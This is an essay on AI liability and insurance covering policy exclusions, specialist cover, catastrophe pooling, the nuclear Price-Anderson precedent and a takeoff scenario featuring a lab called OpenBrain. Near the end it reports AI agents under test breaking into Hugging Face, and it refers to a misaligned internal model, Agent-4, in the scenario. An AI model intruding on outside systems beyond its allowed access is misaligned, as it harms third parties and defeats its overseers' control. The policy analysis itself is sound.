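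Air Canada had to pay C$812 because its chatbot gave a customer false information. Wolf River, which is suing Google for defamation over an AI-written search summary, wants at least $110 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. An insurer needs a rough idea of the average claim to set a premium, and these sums vary too widely to provide one. Even the largest would equal only about two weeks of OpenBrain's 2026 compute budget.

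American victims usually have to prove *negligence*, meaning that the company didn't take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, which applies to some very dangerous activities, they only have to show that the activity caused the harm. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in July 2025.

### Exclusions and new cover

Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers paid for AI losses they had never priced. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). Insurers began to end it in late 2025. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* summarises a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related risks. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company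 could lose its cover because the other side's lawyer alleged in a complaint that it had used AI.

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that most American liability insurers start from. In January 2026, Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, and CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions during the year. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records in force.

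It's unclear how many customers have lost cover. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and most insurers' policies still did not address AI in September, according to Rosanes (2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover instead (Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

Specialists have started to sell the missing cover, usually with conditions. Munich Re pays if a customer's AI does worse than an agreed error rate. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, offers up to $50 million. AIUC covers only companies that meet its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators check them every quarter, so a company that wants the policy has to make its agents safer.

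AI labs can't buy nearly enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Anthropic is paying that settlement out of its own funds. Both companies have explored *captives*, insurers owned by the companies they insure, but a captive has little incentive to challenge its owner. Labs also shift liability to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit most claims to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

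### Why catastrophes break the pool

Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen independently. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI error. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the errors are independent it will almost never pay more than $130 million.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of one defect that hits them all. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has to keep about $10 billion available. If its owners want a 10% return on that money, premiums have to bring in another $1 billion a year, so cover costs about eleven times as much.

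*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. That would have paid for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, but for only about 0.1% of what COVID cost the United States. Most policies also exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, the sort of damage a hostile AI would probably do. A lab that can't pay what it owes is *judgment-proof*, and it has less reason to worry about losses larger than the amount that would bankrupt it.

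### Insurers as private regulators

In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe in advance, while courts could still enforce payment. Developers would be strictly liable, and after a small accident that could have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If one such accident in a hundred turned into a $1 trillion disaster, the lab would pay about $10 billion for each of the others. Weil also supports compulsory insurance.

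Cristian Trout, an AI policy researcher, thinks insurers could do much of the regulating. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), he argues that labs spend too little on safety because they are racing, because rivals benefit from their safety research, and because an accident at one lab would damage the whole industry's reputation. An insurer that covers every lab gains from all of their precautions, just as a fire insurer covering a whole street gains when one owner fireproofs a house. Trout now works for AIUC, which would profit if insurers took on this role, but he did the research before joining.

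"Underwriting Superintelligence", an essay by the founders of AIUC, makes a similar case and suggests that private insurers cover at least the first $10 billion in losses from a catastrophe before the government pays anything.

The record of cyber insurance is a good reason for doubt. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price, checked customers' security only superficially, and reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks. Trout accepts that insurers won't regulate AI well by default. He would make a few frontier labs buy at least about $2 billion of cover for catastrophes, and ban captives. Insurers told him that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6–10% of the limit each year, and he expects that few would sell more than $500 million. The labs would therefore probably need a *mutual*,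 an insurer that its customers own.

The premium wouldn't slow a lab down. At 10%, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year, which OpenBrain spends on compute in under two days. Any effect would have to come from the policy's conditions, above all the threat to withdraw cover. But Trout also calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory", and his plan is partly meant to guarantee that cover exists. A mutual seems unlikely to stop its largest member in the middle of a race.

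A mutual insurer might matter more for what its members learn. If OpenBrain's rivals co-owned its insurer and the insurer inspected internal models, the rivals might hear about Agent-2 in January 2027, six months earlier than in the story. OpenBrain would surely fight to keep its rivals away from those inspections.

### The nuclear precedent

The model for most of these proposals is the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed it in 1957 because private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear power on their own, and has since extended it to 2065. Since 2024, each large reactor site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country pays a share, up to a total of about $16 billion. Above that, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides what to do.

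Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes the same structure for frontier AI, with capped strict liability that falls only on the developer. The cap favors the labs less than it appears to, because bankruptcy already limits what they can pay and no insurer could price unlimited liability. Trout thinks a cap far above $200 billion would lead labs to do less without making them more careful.

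Nuclear insurers have acted like regulators. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on part of the cover, employs engineers who inspect plants and sets premiums partly on what they find. The nuclear industry also created an institute to police itself. When a utility ignored its warnings, the institute once sent them to the utility's board and the government's regulator, getting the two top executives fired. Insurers also estimated the risk much more accurately than the government did. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while the government's latest report at the time estimated one per 20,000. For 100 reactors, that is one every four years instead of one every 200.

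CSIS objects that a reactor accident happens in one known place, while a faulty model can cause losses at thousands of companies at once. This is a strong objection to copying the Act for businesses that use AI. It matters less for accidents inside a lab, since there are even fewer frontier labs than reactors and their operators are known.

Speed is a bigger problem, because insurers usually renegotiate a policy only once a year. If OpenBrain renewed on 1 January 2027, its insurer would next set terms on 1 January 2028, after superintelligence has arrived in the race ending. A policy could allow inspections and cancellation partway through the year, but someone would have to write those terms before the takeoff.

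### Liability during the events of AI 2027

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, Turner and Kokotajlo (2025) test liability using the AI Futures Project's method of writing a policy out as a story. Their story starts when OpenBrain has to choose between keeping Agent-4 and keeping its lead over DeepCent. They conclude that a strict liability law passed in 2026 would not have solved this problem, though it might have prevented some risky public releases.

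They concede that liability fits better if the main danger is people misusing AI, because the courts would still be there afterwards, and that it could help at the margin as part of a larger package. They direct their criticism at people who expect a race and a misaligned AI but still propose liability.

This seems right about October 2027. Agent-4 hasn't harmed anyone outside the company, so there is no one to bring a lawsuit, and a committee that fears both extinction and China has little reason to think about damages. But Turner and Kokotajlo start their analysis too late. A law passed in 2026 would have most of its effect before then, for example by making OpenBrain accept inspections or spend more on safety while it was building Agent-2. I still expect the effect would be modest, since a lab that thinks it is about to win can expect to afford almost any cost.

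Internal models can also harm outsiders well before a catastrophe. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested and were not on sale. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the agents did and $100 million of compute, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the incident. Under Weil's proposal, a court could also have made OpenAI pay damages for harm that might have happened. Insurers, however, are moving to limit coverage. Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

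The conclusion is weaker if labs sell their best models widely, as Leicht expects they will have to. If OpenBrain had sold Agent-2 in January 2027, customers would have found its faults, some would have sued, and insurers would have had claims to base premiums on. Insurers could then have refused to cover businesses that used the model until it passed certain tests. That would affect which models reach the market and when, but not how OpenBrain uses the same model in its own research. Liability might encourage secrecy, because a lab that pays for harm from the models it sells has another reason to keep the best ones in-house.

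### Effects on products and on the takeoff

Insurers will probably have much more effect on how fast AI products spread than on when a takeoff starts. CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, and that in the worst case exclusions could halt the AI revolution. Lack of insurance could plausibly stop a small supplier whose customers demand proof of it, but it clearly hasn't stopped the labs, which have kept growing with a small fraction of the cover they need. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends such checks.

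Slower sales could still affect the labs by reducing their revenue. If exclusions cost OpenBrain 10% of its $35 billion in 2026 revenue and investors didn't make up the difference, it could buy about 9% less compute, which would set it back by less than a month. Losing half its revenue would set it back about five months, but nothing insurers have done so far would cause a loss near that size.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about uninsurable AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. In March 2026 the Chinese government told insurers to expand their cover for AI and other priority technologies, so if insurers' exclusions for AI do slow its adoption, they will probably slow it more in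 the United States than in China.
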